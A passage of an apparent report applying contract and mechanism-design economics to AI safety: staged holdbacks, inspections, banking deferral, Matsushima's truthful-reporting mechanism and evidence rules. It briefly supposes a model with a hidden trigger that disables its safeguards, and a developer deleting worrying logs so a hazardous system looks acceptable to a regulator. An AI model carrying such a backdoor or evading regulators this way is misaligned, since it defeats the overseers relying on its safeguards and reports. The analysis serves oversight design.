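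The principle can make other companies' results relevant. If a new attack method breaks every developer's system in the same week, a careful developer's system would probably have failed too. The failure is therefore weak evidence of careless testing, and a good contract would reduce the forfeit. But developers would also fail together if they had all tested hastily, so a contract should excuse a common failure only if careful testing would not have prevented it.

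Charging for minor incidents can also reduce the forfeit needed for a serious failure. Suppose the chance of a minor verified incident in the first six months is 40% after hasty testing and 15% after careful testing (both figures are invented). A $60m charge for such an incident would add $15m to the developer's incentive to test carefully. The forfeit would then need to provide only the remaining $25m of incentive, so it could fall from $500m to about $313m. This works only if outsiders can detect minor incidents, since the developer would otherwise have a reason to hide them.

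### When to pay

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's *Only Time Will Tell* (2021) studies pay for work whose consequences appear slowly. In its model, which is not specific to any industry, an agent makes one hidden choice at the start, and evidence about it then accumulates. Waiting never makes the evidence worse, because a payer with three years of records could ignore the last two. But the agent is more impatient than the payer, so delaying a payment reduces its value to the agent faster than it reduces its cost to the payer.

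The 2019 working version of *Only Time Will Tell* measures the evidence by the best record that an agent could have at each date. When care makes failures less frequent, the best record is one with no failures, and its informativeness is:

*I*(*t*) = 1 − (chance of no failure by *t* after haste) / (chance of no failure by *t* after care)

At three years this is 1 − 0.90/0.98, or about 0.082. Dividing the $40m cost of care by that figure gives $490m, the average bonus already calculated.

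How long the payer should wait depends on whether it is offering more than the agent could earn elsewhere. If so, the payer wants to reduce that excess, the agent's rent, and can do so with better evidence. It should then wait until the percentage growth rate of informativeness falls to the difference between the agent's and the payer's discount rates. For the running example, suppose failures arrive at a constant rate over the three years, the developer discounts at 10% a year, and the payer does not discount.

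| Clean record required | Bonus needed | Average cost to the payer |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $1.58bn | $1.57bn |
| Two years | $889m | $877m |
| Three years | $666m | $652m |

The third year increases informativeness by almost half, which outweighs the 10% cost of delay. If the system stayed in use unchanged and failures kept arriving at the same rates, the cheapest payment date would be about nine years after release. But few AI systems stay unchanged for that long, and waiting reveals nothing more once nobody uses the system. The payer in the example should therefore wait the full three years before paying.

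If the agent has good alternatives, the payer has to give it a fixed amount of value to accept the job. Better evidence can then no longer reduce the agent's rent, so the payer only wants to avoid the cost of delaying payment. According to *Only Time Will Tell*, the best contract in this case pays earlier than it would otherwise and needs at most two payment dates, the second only if evidence arrives unevenly. The early payment mainly makes the job worth accepting, and the later one lets the payer use evidence that arrives late.

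A holdback from a price the developer would receive anyway is close to this case. Holding back $889m for two years gives the same incentive as holding back $666m for three years, but costs the careful developer about $164m in delay and expected losses instead of about $176m. A large contract can therefore hold back more money for a shorter time, provided the developer can manage without the cash.

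Early evidence can also be misleading. In one example in *Only Time Will Tell*, an agent chooses between a short-term approach and a better long-term one. The long-term approach is less likely to succeed at first and more likely to succeed later, so an early failure followed by a success is the strongest evidence that the agent chose it. Similarly, an AI developer that strips out safeguards may have happier customers in the first months, because the system refuses fewer requests. A bonus for good early reviews would then reward the developer for removing safeguards.

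### A three-stage holdback

A risk-averse agent prefers to receive its pay over several dates, and *Only Time Will Tell* finds that the standard for earning a given amount should then rise over time. The developer may also need cash for salaries and computing. Suppose a single large customer, such as a national health service, pays most of the $900m and releases the money it holds back in three instalments. It pays each instalment only if no serious failure has been verified by that date.

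| Date | Instalment | Value today of the incentive for care |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | $100m | $2.5m |
| End of year 2 | $200m | $9.0m |
| End of year 3 | $474m | $28.5m |
| Total | $774m | $40.0m |

The chance of a clean first year is 99.3% after careful testing and 96.5% after hasty testing, so careful testing makes the first instalment worth about $2.8m more on average, or $2.5m after a year's discounting. The other rows are calculated the same way. The instalments total $108m more than a single holdback at three years would need, because the early ones rely on weaker evidence. In return, a developer with a clean record receives $300m before the final date.

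The schedule holds back 86% of the value of the release, which few suppliers would accept. If a neutral third party held the money in escrow and it earned the developer's full discount rate of 10% a year, the last instalment could fall to $329m. Someone would have to fund that interest, so the delay would still cost money. The customer should also make the last payment some months after the third year ends, to leave time to verify late failures.

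The calculation treats care as a single decision made before release. But developers also patch their systems and monitor their use after release, and a large final instalment gives them a reason to keep doing so. Equal instalments would weaken that incentive in the third year and increase the total holdback to about $920m.

### Inspections in place of larger stakes

All of these sums are large because a serious failure is rare even after hasty testing. An inspection can catch carelessness that happens to cause no failure. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* models an agent that privately chooses how much effort to put into its service and whether to take a costly safety step. Skipping the step creates some probability of a disaster, which otherwise cannot happen. The payer can inspect the agent at random before the result is known. An inspection shows for certain whether the agent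 took the safety step but reveals nothing about its effort on the service. The agent receives a share of the value it produces, or nothing if it fails an inspection or causes a disaster.

Without inspections, no share of the value can make the agent careful if the chance of disaster is below the cost of safety divided by the largest expected value the agent can produce. In the running example, that threshold is 40/900, or about 4.4%. If skipping the safety step led to disaster 4% of the time, even an agent that received the whole $900m would skip it, because it would save $40m and lose only $36m on average.

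A version of the model adapted to the example shows how strongly inspections can reduce the stake. Suppose the developer also loses its stake if an inspector finds that it tested hastily, and inspectors visit with probability *b*. Hasty testing now leads to a loss with probability *b* + 0.10(1 − *b*), and careful testing with probability 0.02, so the condition becomes:

*F* × (0.08 + 0.9*b*) ≥ 40

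| Chance of inspection | Smallest stake |
|---|---|
| 0% | $500m |
| 10% | $235m |
| 25% | $131m |
| 50% | $75m |

The first few inspections reduce the cost of a bonus the most. If an inspection cost $20m, a 10% chance of one would cost the payer $2m on average and reduce the average cost of a bonus from $490m to about $231m. But the table's figures hold only if inspectors always recognise hasty testing. If they recognised it half the time, a 10% chance of inspection would lower the stake only to $320m. This is a concern for AI because an inspector would have to judge how hard a red team tried, as well as whether it did any testing.

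Inspections and pay are substitutes in the model, so when inspections become more expensive, the payer inspects less and pays more. This is also why a costlier safety step does not always require more inspection. The higher pay that comes with it gives the agent more to lose.

A regulator with several developers and a fixed number of inspectors has to decide whom to inspect. In one simulation in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, the agents were identical except for the cost of inspecting them. The payer did best by leaving a substantial share of the agents who were expensive to inspect uninspected and paying them more to act safely. A company could therefore gain by making itself difficult to inspect. This is a reason for AI regulators to set the terms of auditors' access rather than leave them to each developer.

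A customer can decide whether to inspect based on an earlier check instead of at random. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer that pays an AI provider by results but cannot see which model produced them, so the provider can secretly save money by using a cheaper model. The customer first runs a cheap check and, depending on the outcome, may pay for a better check.

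In a test with data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, the cheap check was the length of the answer and the expensive one was a comparison with a reference answer from another model, GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the customer compared only short answers with the reference and paid $0.47 for each one judged better. Long answers received $0.03 each without further inspection. This contract made it worthwhile for the provider to use its most expensive model, and it left the customer 14% better off than the best contract without a choice of checks. These results were calculated from benchmark data, not observed in real purchases, and they concern answer quality rather than safety. A safety contract could similarly require a costly investigation only when a system's incident reports looked unusual.

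Saig and colleagues also point out that, in theory, a customer can make random inspections as rare as it likes by promising a large enough reward for passing one. This leads to enormous payments that the provider has only a tiny chance of receiving. No real customer could fund those payments, and a provider with even slight risk aversion would refuse the deal. One remedy is a rule that an inspection can only reduce the payment. The forfeits in the example satisfy that rule, but their size is limited by what the developer can pay.

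### Deferred bonuses in banking

Banking is the best-known example of holding back pay while risks become visible. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators worried that annual bonuses rewarded bankers for bets that might go wrong only years later. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) describes the UK rules that followed, which required banks to defer variable pay for three to seven years. Banks could also claw back this pay (reclaim it after paying it out) for seven to ten years if performance turned out to be severely poor. The rules covered 1,746 employees at Barclays alone.

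The UK has since shortened the wait. Some senior managers previously waited seven years for the last of their deferred pay. A further retention period of six to twelve months followed, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The PRA and the FCA, the UK's main financial regulators, proposed in their consultation to require five years for these managers and four for less senior risk-takers, according to the Bank of England's final policy statement, *PS21/25*. The final rules set a single four-year minimum, as Freshfields' *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses* (2025) reports.

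Senior managers can also receive their deferred bonuses in even stages from the time of the award, instead of waiting three years for the first payment. The new rules date from 16 October 2025 and apply to performance years that begin after that, according to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked*. At the same time, the regulators strongly encouraged banks to tie bonuses more closely to failures of risk management. Like the three-stage holdback, this approach accepts a shorter wait and relies more on choosing the right evidence.

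Whether compulsory deferral makes banks safer is less clear. Hoffmann and colleagues argue from a theoretical model that it often does not, because a bank's shareholders write the pay contracts. If shareholders profit from excessive risk, for instance because they expect a government rescue, they will adjust whatever the rules don't restrict, such as salaries or the size of the bonus. Deferral makes pay more expensive, but shareholders will choose a more cautious strategy only if deferral raises the cost of rewarding risky behaviour more than the cost of rewarding cautious behaviour.

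In the model, moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only if the affected bankers have well-paid alternatives. When their alternatives are poor, the effect depends on how quickly failures reveal what the bankers did. Very long deferral always increases risk. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators first make shareholders put up more of their own money, and use moderate deferral only where such capital rules are restricted.

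The argument also applies to AI companies, except that their shareholders may welcome risk because outsiders bear the harm, even if nobody expects a rescue. A rule that deferred managers' bonuses would not remove that motive, and the board could still reward managers for a fast release in other ways. Forfeits and holdbacks imposed on the company itself avoid this problem because they give it a reason to write pay contracts that reward care. The company also knows more than a regulator about which employees can influence the risk.

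### Payment by results for medicines

Health services have used similar agreements to buy medicines whose benefits were uncertain. In 2007 the maker of Velcade, a drug for a blood cancer called multiple myeloma, agreed to refund the National Health Service the cost of the drug for patients who did not respond. Doctors measured response with a blood test after at most four cycles of treatment. The outcome was specific, it appeared within months, and there were enough patients for luck to average out. Serious AI failures are usually harder to specify, slower to appear and too rare for luck to average out, although a hospital could write a comparable clause for a diagnostic system that makes thousands of checkable predictions a year.

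An earlier British scheme for multiple sclerosis drugs had a harder task. Starting in 2002, it was meant to follow patients for ten years and cut prices if the drugs worked less well than expected. The first results, after two years, were worse than predicted, but the scheme's advisers judged it too early to cut prices, partly because it was uncertain how the patients would have fared without treatment. An AI contract that pays for a lower failure rate would face the same difficulty, so it should specify in advance the comparison it will use and the date by which the evidence must be good enough to act on.

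## Matsushima's mechanism for truthful safety reports

Bonuses and forfeits can make careful testing worthwhile, but a regulator must decide on release before any safety outcome exists. The companies that worked on the system may already know that it is dangerous and prefer not to say so. Matsushima's theorem, published in Social Choice and Welfare in 2019, concerns how a decision-maker can get the truth from such a group. It applies when three or more participants all know the state and the decision-maker can verify the state after deciding. A suitable mechanism then exists for every social choice function. It needs only small fines, which nobody pays if the participants behave as the theory predicts.

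Matsushima does not discuss AI, so this section applies the mechanism to a hypothetical AI model. Suppose the model is hazardous if it has one specific defect, such as a hidden trigger that switches off its safeguards, and a thorough examination after the release decision always finds the defect if it is there. The developer, its auditor and its compute supplier (the company that rents it computing power) all know whether the model is hazardous. The regulator does not, and wants to release the model only if it is safe. To make the regulator's task as hard as possible, suppose each of the three companies gains $900m from release even if the model is hazardous. A real auditor would usually gain far less.

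### Good and bad equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant would gain by changing only its own choice. *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2018) splits implementation into two requirements. A good equilibrium has to exist, and every equilibrium has to lead to the desired decision.

The second requirement is harder to meet. Suppose the regulator asks each company once whether the model is hazardous, follows the majority, and later fines each company that lied $10m. If the model is hazardous, it is an equilibrium for all three to tell the truth, because a company that lied alone would not change the majority and would be fined $10m. But in another equilibrium, the developer and the supplier say the model is safe while the auditor tells the truth. Either liar could stop the release by being honest, but it would give up $900m to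 avoid a $10m fine. With a single round of reports, the regulator could rule out this equilibrium only by raising the fine above $900m.

Matsushima predicts behaviour by iterative dominance instead of assuming that participants reach an equilibrium. This method deletes every message that is strictly worse for its sender than some other message, whatever the other participants send. It then repeats the test on the messages that remain, until no more can be deleted. The mechanism works if each participant is left with only one message and those messages lead to the right decision. The game then has no equilibrium that leads to a wrong decision, even if participants can choose their messages at random.

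### Why the regulator needs verification

Without verification, a social choice function has to satisfy Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the designer wants decision *a* in one state, and in a second state every participant still likes *a* at least as much as each alternative they liked no better than *a* in the first. Maskin monotonicity requires the designer to want *a* in the second state too.

The condition is necessary because the participants could send the same messages in both states. If messages that lead to *a* are an equilibrium in the first state, no participant can get a decision it prefers to *a* by changing only its own message. This remains true in the second state because *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in the second state too, and they lead to *a* even if the designer doesn't want it there.

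In the example, all three companies prefer release in both states, so the regulator would have to make the same decision in both. Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Implementation with Evidence*, state more generally that without evidence, no mechanism can implement different decisions in two states if every participant has the same preferences in both. Preferences would differ between the states if the auditor wanted to stop hazardous models and release safe ones, but the regulator would then be relying on the auditor's good intentions.

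Economists have partly avoided the condition by accepting a decision that is right with a probability just below one. According to Matsushima, this approach relies on expected utility. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, add that the rare wrong decision may be very far from the desired one. For the regulator, that could mean a small chance of releasing a hazardous model. The approach would not help in this example anyway, because it achieves nothing when preferences do not vary with the state, as Kartik and Tercieux note.

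Verification removes the need for the condition because the fines can depend on the truth. A company that calls the model safe pays nothing if the model is safe and a fine if it is hazardous. The same messages therefore lead to different payments in the two states, so an equilibrium in one need not be an equilibrium in the other, even if the companies' preferences about release are the same in both.

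### How the mechanism works

Matsushima's mechanism uses a method that he and the economist Dilip Abreu introduced in 1992. The method divides one decision into many small pieces.

1. Each participant submits *K* reports at the same time, in a numbered list. Each report names a state.
2. The decision-maker draws a number from 1 to *K*, with equal chances, and uses only the reports with that number.
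3. If all participants, or all but one, name the same state in those reports, the decision-maker takes the decision it wants in that state. Otherwise it takes a fallback decision that it chose in advance.
4. After the decision, the decision-maker verifies the state. The participant whose first lie comes earliest in the lists pays a fine of ε₁. If several participants tie for the earliest lie, each pays the full fine.
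5. Each participant also pays ε₂/*K* for every lie in its own list.

"Earliest" refers to position in the list, because everyone submits all the reports at once. If the developer's first lie is in report 7 and the supplier's is in report 12, only the developer pays the larger fine.

In the example, ε₁ is $9m, ε₂ is $1m and *K* is 101. A company then pays about $9,900 for each lie and at most $10m in total. With three companies and two states, at least two companies always agree, so the regulator never needs the fallback decision.

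Each numbered report has a 1 in 101 chance of deciding the outcome. Changing it can therefore shift the expected value of the decision by at most $900m/101, or about $8.91m, which is less than the $9m fine. The division makes each lie less valuable, but the fine for the earliest lie stays whole. The regulator can make the fine as small as it likes, provided it asks for enough reports:

*K* > (most that a participant could gain from the decision) / ε₁

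| Fine for the earliest lie | Reports needed from each company |
|---|---|
| $90m | 11 |
| $9m | 101 |
| $900,000 | 1,001 |
| $9,000 | 100,001 |

### Why only honest reports survive

Suppose the model is hazardous. When the developer writes the first report on its list, it does not know what the auditor and the supplier will write in theirs, but it has only two possibilities to consider.

At least one of the others might lie in its first report. If the developer also lies in its own first report, it is among the earliest liars and pays $9m. If it tells the truth, someone else has lied before it, so it avoids that fine whatever it writes in its other 100 reports. Telling the truth in the first report costs the developer at most $8.91m in expected value and saves it at least $9m.

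In the remaining case, the other two both tell the truth in their first reports. They outvote the developer, so its lie cannot change the decision but still costs it about $9,900. The lie might also trigger the $9m fine, but the proof does not rely on this, because the developer might owe the fine anyway for a later lie.

Honesty in the first report is therefore strictly better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the auditor and the supplier. This eliminates every list that begins with a lie. Each company then knows that the others' first reports will be true, so anyone who lies in the second report will be among the earliest liars. The same argument therefore rules out lies in the second report, then the third, and so on by induction, until only completely honest lists remain after 101 rounds.

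When both companies plan to start lying at the same report, either can gain by starting one report later. Suppose the developer and the supplier both plan to lie in all 101 reports while the auditor tells the truth. If the developer switches only its first report to the truth, it gives up $8.91m in expected value but saves about $9.01m in fines, a gain of about $99,000. The supplier then gets nothing for lying in its first report, because the other two outvote it, so it drops that lie too. Both companies now start lying at report 2, and either can gain by waiting until report 3. The same incentive applies at each later report, so no starting point is stable.

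Matsushima assumes only that participants prefer more money to less, and that a small enough change in the odds or the payment changes their satisfaction only slightly. They need not maximize expected utility. The second assumption rules out some kinds of behaviour, which a later section discusses.

The mechanism can encourage care even though it does not directly pay for it. A developer that expects the regulator to learn the truth also expects to lose the $900m if its model turns out to be hazardous. It would therefore spend $40m on careful testing if this made a hazardous model at least 4.4 percentage points less likely.

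### Do the assumptions fit AI?

The mechanism requires every participant to know the state and to know that the others know it. A developer will usually know more about its model than an auditor with limited access, and a compute supplier may know how many chips the developer used but little about what the model does. An honest company that makes a mistake also pays the fine. If the other two companies told the truth, an auditor with a 10% chance of wrongly calling a hazardous model safe in all its reports would expect to lose about $1m. The auditor would presumably add that to its fee or decline the work.

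The regulator also has to verify the state whether or not it allows the model's release. This is feasible for some defects, because an examiner can study a stored copy of an unreleased model. Other hazards appear only in use, so a regulator that held the model back would never learn whether it was right to do so (the selective-observation problem).

If the regulator could discover the hazard only by releasing the model, the companies would pay fines only after a release, and the mechanism could fail badly. The developer and the supplier could tell the truth in their first two reports and lie in the other 99. The regulator would then release the hazardous model with a probability of 98%. If either company told the truth in one more report, it would save at most $8.84m in expected fines but give up $8.91m in expected value, so both would keep lying. False alarms would also go unpunished. If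 both companies wanted to stop a safe model, they could call it hazardous in every report, and no release would expose the lie.

Verification has to be accurate as well as certain to happen. If the examiner wrongly reported a defect, three honest companies would each owe $10m.

The assumption that the list of states is finite is the easiest to relax. A model's chance of causing a serious failure could be any number between 0% and 100%, but the regulator could group the possibilities into bands, such as above and below the 18% limit for release. Matsushima also notes that the proof works for infinitely many states without substantial changes, although the lists of possible messages would then be infinite too. In practice, the regulator might have more trouble listing the relevant hazards in advance, since nobody can report a state that is missing from the list.

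The regulator also needs to know roughly how much the companies stand to gain. If release were worth $2bn to one of them, a single report out of 101 could shift $19.8m of value. A $9m fine would no longer be enough, and the regulator would need 223 reports. If it is unsure of the gains, it could ask for many more reports than it expects to need, but the companies would then have to follow a longer chain of reasoning.

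Collusion is a more serious threat. If all three companies lied in every report, each would gain $900m and pay $10m. Two colluding companies would be enough, because they could outvote the third. Iterative dominance rules out collusion only because each company chooses its own reports and can undercut its partners by telling the truth. A secret contract with a penalty of more than $10m for telling the truth would remove that temptation.

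Collusion would be profitable even if only the developer benefited from release. The developer could pay the supplier $10m to cover the supplier's fines, pay $10m in fines itself, and still be $880m better off. To make such a deal unprofitable, the two companies' fines would have to exceed $900m between them, but the mechanism's main advantage is that it works with small fines. The regulator could instead make secret agreements between participants illegal and choose participants with few business ties to the developer, avoiding, for example, a compute supplier that owns shares in it.

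### When only the developer knows

Matsushima extends the theorem to cases where each participant has private information. The state is then the combination of everyone's information, and each participant reports only its own part. The extension works with as few as two participants, but the social choice function must satisfy ex-post incentive compatibility, meaning that no participant would gain by misreporting even after learning everyone else's information.

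In symbols, let ω be the true state and *f*(ω) the decision the regulator wants in it. Let *f*(ω′ᵢ, ω₋ᵢ) be the decision if participant *i* misreports its part and everyone else is honest. For every participant, every state and every possible misreport, the condition is:

*u*ᵢ(*f*(ω), 0, ω) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*f*(ω′ᵢ, ω₋ᵢ), 0, ω)

The participant's payment is zero. Even without fines, the rule has to make honesty at least as good as lying, because the mechanism's fines may be too small to outweigh a large gain from lying.

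The condition fails if only the developer knows whether the model is hazardous and it wants the model released either way. If the model is hazardous, an honest report leads the regulator to hold it back, and the developer gets nothing. A false report leads to release and earns the developer $900m, and nobody else has the information to contradict it. If the auditor and the supplier also know the truth, the condition holds automatically, because their reports outvote the developer's false one.

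If the developer had to forfeit more than $900m for releasing a hazardous model, it would again have an incentive to be honest. Matsushima cites earlier work showing that payments based on later facts make honest reporting easier to secure, but he himself aims to rule out bad equilibria with small payments. A regulator could combine the two approaches by first making the developer bear enough of the harm that it would not want to release a hazardous model, then using Matsushima's mechanism to address any remaining bad equilibria.

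Whether the condition holds also depends on who has the information. If the auditor alone knew about the defect and had no stake in the release, it would gain nothing by lying, so the condition would hold. This is a reason to let auditors run their own tests instead of relying on results the developer chooses to share.

### Would anyone reason through 101 rounds?

Economists argued over whether people would behave as this kind of mechanism requires long before Matsushima's verification theorem. *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms* (Glazer and Rosenthal, 1992) discussed a game in which two players would naturally coordinate on the outcome that paid both more. An Abreu–Matsushima mechanism could in theory lead them to the worse outcome through many rounds of iterative dominance. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that real players would ignore that reasoning and choose the more obvious outcome.

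In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) replied that conventional decision theory already accepts this logic. Critics had pointed to paradoxes in games where players take turns and may see an opponent make a move no rational player would make. Abreu and Matsushima answered that players in their mechanism move simultaneously, so they never have to make sense of such a move. According to Matsushima's later summary, the two also argued that people need to recognise that the long chain is only one simple step repeated many times.

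Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, ran laboratory experiments on the dispute. In the first, pairs of students at Pennsylvania State University chose between red and blue. Each student earned 480 points if both chose red, 240 if both chose blue, and nothing if they chose differently. In a trial without fines, students chose red 22 times out of 24.

Sefton and Yavaş then divided the game into 4, 8 or 12 pieces to see whether a fine could make students choose blue. Each student submitted a list of choices, and each matching pair of choices earned an equal fraction of the original points. The student who chose red earlier in the list lost 90 points, or both did if they tied. With 8 or 12 pieces, the fine was larger than the value of one red match, so iterative dominance predicted lists of only blue. With 4 pieces, the fine was too small for that prediction. Each version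 had 30 students, who played one practice round and 14 paid rounds against different opponents.

The students did almost the opposite of what the theory predicted. With 8 or 12 pieces, very few lists were entirely blue, and in the last seven rounds only about 1 in 30 matched the prediction. With 4 pieces, 29 of the 30 lists in the final round were entirely blue. Students in all three versions typically chose blue about three or four times and then switched to red for the rest. They seemed to follow the reasoning for about four steps and then stop, so more of the list was red when there were more pieces.

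In a second experiment with another 90 students, blue paid both players more but was riskier. The fine was 160 points, and the mechanism did somewhat better. With 12 pieces, 38% of lists were entirely blue, compared with 43% with 4 pieces. With 8 pieces, the number of entirely blue lists fell from 11 of 30 in the first round to none in the last.

The first experiment is closer to the AI example, because the regulator also wants an outcome that all the participants like less. If the three companies reasoned through only four steps and lied in the other 97 reports, the regulator would have a 96% chance of releasing a hazardous model. However, neither experiment tested a mechanism with verification. Blue was also an arbitrary label, whereas the truth is an obvious choice for companies to agree on, particularly if lying is illegal. The students earned only about $13 on average, and companies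 with $900m at stake could hire economists to explain the game.

Explaining the mechanism's logic to the players might help, as Abreu and Matsushima had suggested. Sefton and Yavaş did not explain it to their students, partly because they worried that the students would do what the experimenter seemed to want. They also pointed out that understanding the logic is not enough, since each player has to believe that the others understand it too. With 101 reports, the developer has to believe that the auditor believes that the supplier is rational, and so on for many more steps.

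Experience helps to some extent. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, ran a similar game with 10 pieces and a 50-point fine. None of the 43 games in the first paid round ended as predicted, but 30% did by the last round. Over all paid rounds, 15% of games ended as predicted, although 95% of lists passed the first step of the reasoning. In the last seven rounds, 59% of games in one session ended as predicted, but none did in two others. A version in which players took turns did no better, with 10% of games ending as predicted over the paid rounds.

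Katok and colleagues mention another study in which a mechanism of this type worked better when the same two people played each other repeatedly. A developer, its auditor and its supplier might also deal with each other for years. But this would give them more opportunities to collude, and regulators could not let them practise on dozens of hazardous models.

### Mechanisms with fewer steps

A regulator could shorten the reasoning by using larger fines. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden describe a mechanism with only two rounds of deletion and two participants. The first participant's report determines the decision, and that participant pays a fine if the two reports differ. The second participant's report affects neither the decision nor that participant's own payment, so the second participant tells the truth if they prefer honesty even slightly. The first participant then has to tell the truth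 to avoid the fine.

In the example, the developer's report could determine the decision, and the auditor's report could be used to check it. The regulator would not need to verify anything later, but the fine would have to exceed $900m. The mechanism would also depend on the auditor's preference for honesty, which Kartik and colleagues allow to be arbitrarily small. If the preference is that weak, the developer could overcome it with a very small bribe.

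Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, propose another two-stage design. In theory, it can implement any social choice function when the participants know the state, and it still works if their information is slightly incomplete. In experiments, participants reported truthfully more often than under several earlier mechanisms, and were willing to use the design when given a choice. Those results make short mechanisms a more promising starting point for safety reports than a list of 101, although the experiments did not involve companies that could gain hundreds of millions of dollars by lying together.

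## Contracts when the evidence is partial or statistical

Matsushima's mechanism works only if the regulator can eventually check everything the companies reported, but after an AI release the regulator may learn only whether the system failed. In *Partial ex-post verifiability and unique implementation of social choice functions*, Matsushima (2020) says that full verification is generally unrealistic and studies what a decision-maker can achieve by verifying only one part of the state. The AI examples below again apply a general theory.

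### How one verified fact can expose other lies

In the new model, one part of the state becomes public after the decision. Each participant privately observes one of the other parts, and nobody can ever verify those.

When only part of the state will become public, the participants can lie together about the rest. Suppose a regulator asked three companies to report the whole state and accepted the majority's report. The companies could tell the truth about the part that will become public and agree on one lie about the rest. Nothing that came out later would contradict them, and if one company told the truth alone, the other two would outvote it.

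Matsushima solves this by asking for reports twice. In the first stage, each participant knows only its own part of the state and reports that. Everyone then learns the whole state and submits a numbered list of reports, as in the full-verification mechanism. Only these lists affect the decision. The regulator now fines departures from a reference that combines the first-stage reports with the verified part of the state, so the scheme depends on truthful first-stage reports.

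*Implementation, Verification, and Detection* (Matsushima, 2015) gives a simple example. The state has a verified part, followed by one part for each of three participants. Each part is a 1, a 2 or a 3, and everyone knows that each part differs from the one before it. The parts could be 2, 1, 3 and 2, for instance, but never 2, 2, 3 and 1, because the first two are the same.

Suppose participant 1 sees a 1. It knows that the verified part must be a 2 or a 3, but not which.

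| Participant 1 reports | If the verified part is 2 | If the verified part is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | No fine | No fine |
| 2 | Fine | No fine |
| 3 | No fine | Fine |

Participant 1 risks a fine by telling either lie but not by telling the truth, and has nothing to gain from lying because first-stage reports do not affect the decision. Even a small fine is enough to deter lying, provided it is larger than the total of all fines at later steps.

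Participant 2 can work this out, so it expects a true report from participant 1. If participant 2 sees a 3, participant 1 must have seen a 1 or a 2. Reporting either of those numbers would expose participant 2 if participant 1 had seen the same number. Participant 2 therefore tells the truth as well. Participant 3 then faces the same problem with participant 2's report, and so on down the line, which takes *n* steps for *n* participants.

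Participant 1 must report before it learns the verified part. If it saw a 1 and already knew that the verified part was a 2, it could safely report a 3. If the verified part in an AI scheme were a future safety outcome, the first participant could not cheat this way, because nobody would know the outcome yet. But the regulator would also have to collect the auditor's findings before the auditor saw the developer's, and companies that work together on a release usually share such findings early.

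Matsushima calls the general condition full detection. A lie is detectable if it rules out some combination of the other parts that the participant's true information allows. The regulator first eliminates the lies that the verified part can expose, then the lies that the remaining reports can expose, and so on. Full detection holds if only the truth is left at the end. The regulator can then implement any social choice function with small fines that honest participants never pay. The proof does not assume expected utility.

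Matsushima also proves that full detection is necessary if the regulator asks each participant only for its own part of the state and the participants care only about money. Under these conditions, no system of payments can make honesty the only behaviour that survives iterative dominance unless there is full detection. The regulator may not need full detection if its decision does not depend on the facts that participants can misreport safely. The 2015 paper proves a version of the theorem for such cases.

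### Why an AI failure rarely starts the chain

The chain starts only if the verified fact rules out some reports, and a safety outcome rarely does. In the running example, a failure and a clean record are both possible whether the risk is 2% or 25%, so the regulator cannot expose even the first lie.

Matsushima defends the condition by citing behavioural economics research that finds people tend to treat very rare events as impossible. If everyone rounded the 2% down to zero, a failure would expose a developer that had claimed a 2% risk while knowing it was 25%. But one in 50 developers that honestly claimed 2% would also have a failure and pay the fine. An evaluator that exaggerated a 2% risk as 25% would never be caught, because a clean record is possible under either claim.

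Vague reports cause a similar problem. One of Matsushima's examples is a line of companies in which no company's finances are ever the opposite extreme of its neighbour's. The proof requires a stronger condition, that every financial state, including a middling one, has its own opposite that the neighbour never shows. If only "good" and "bad" ruled each other out, a company in good health could report that it was middling without risk, because "middling" is compatible with everything. An auditor could similarly protect itself by calling every system a moderate risk.

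Matsushima notes in the 2019 working version of the same paper that this kind of implementation generally fails if every combination of the parts is possible. If each private signal implies different odds for the verified part, the regulator can instead use those odds to pay participants for accurate forecasts, which the next section covers. Honest participants would then face some payments.

### Evidence that a participant can withhold

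Different odds may not be enough if the participants supply the evidence. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) studies participants who all know the state and can prove some facts about it before the decision. When everyone knows what each participant can prove in each state, the decision-maker can tell two states apart if at least one participant's evidence differs between them.

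This is no longer true when chance determines who has which evidence. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) gives the example of a plaintiff who has a certain document 60% of the time if the damage was medium and 40% of the time if it was high. A plaintiff with medium damage can claim high damage and withhold the document a third of the time that she has it. She then produces it 40% of the time, as a truthful plaintiff with high damage would, so the court cannot tell the two apart. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. They prove that a decision-maker who cannot rely on participants' preferences can implement a social choice function only if no perfect deception makes one state look like another that requires a different decision.

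An AI developer could do the same with its logs. Suppose a hazardous system produces a worrying log in 60% of test periods and an acceptable system does so in 40%. The developer of the hazardous system could delete a third of its worrying logs, leaving them in 40% of periods, the same as for the acceptable system. The regulator could prevent this by having an outsider collect the logs, or by asking for evidence that an acceptable system sometimes produces and a hazardous one never can.

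### Licences whose value depends on later results

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI directly. Its regulator gathers the evidence itself but sees only how a system behaves on a finite sample of uses. The regulator wants every compliant provider to enter the market and every non-compliant one to stay out.

An ordinary pass-or-fail test can encourage providers to submit non-compliant systems. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of these systems and a pass is worth $900m. Submitting one is then worth $45m on average, so a provider will apply whenever the application fee is below that amount. It might also submit several non-compliant systems in the hope that one passes. A stricter test reduces this incentive, but a very strict one fails so many compliant systems that their providers may stop applying.

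Singh and colleagues instead make the provider bet on its own system.

1. The regulator sets an entry fee, *C*, and publishes a menu of licences. Each licence states how much the provider may earn for each possible result, up to a cap, *R*.
2. The provider pays the fee and chooses a licence, or stays out.
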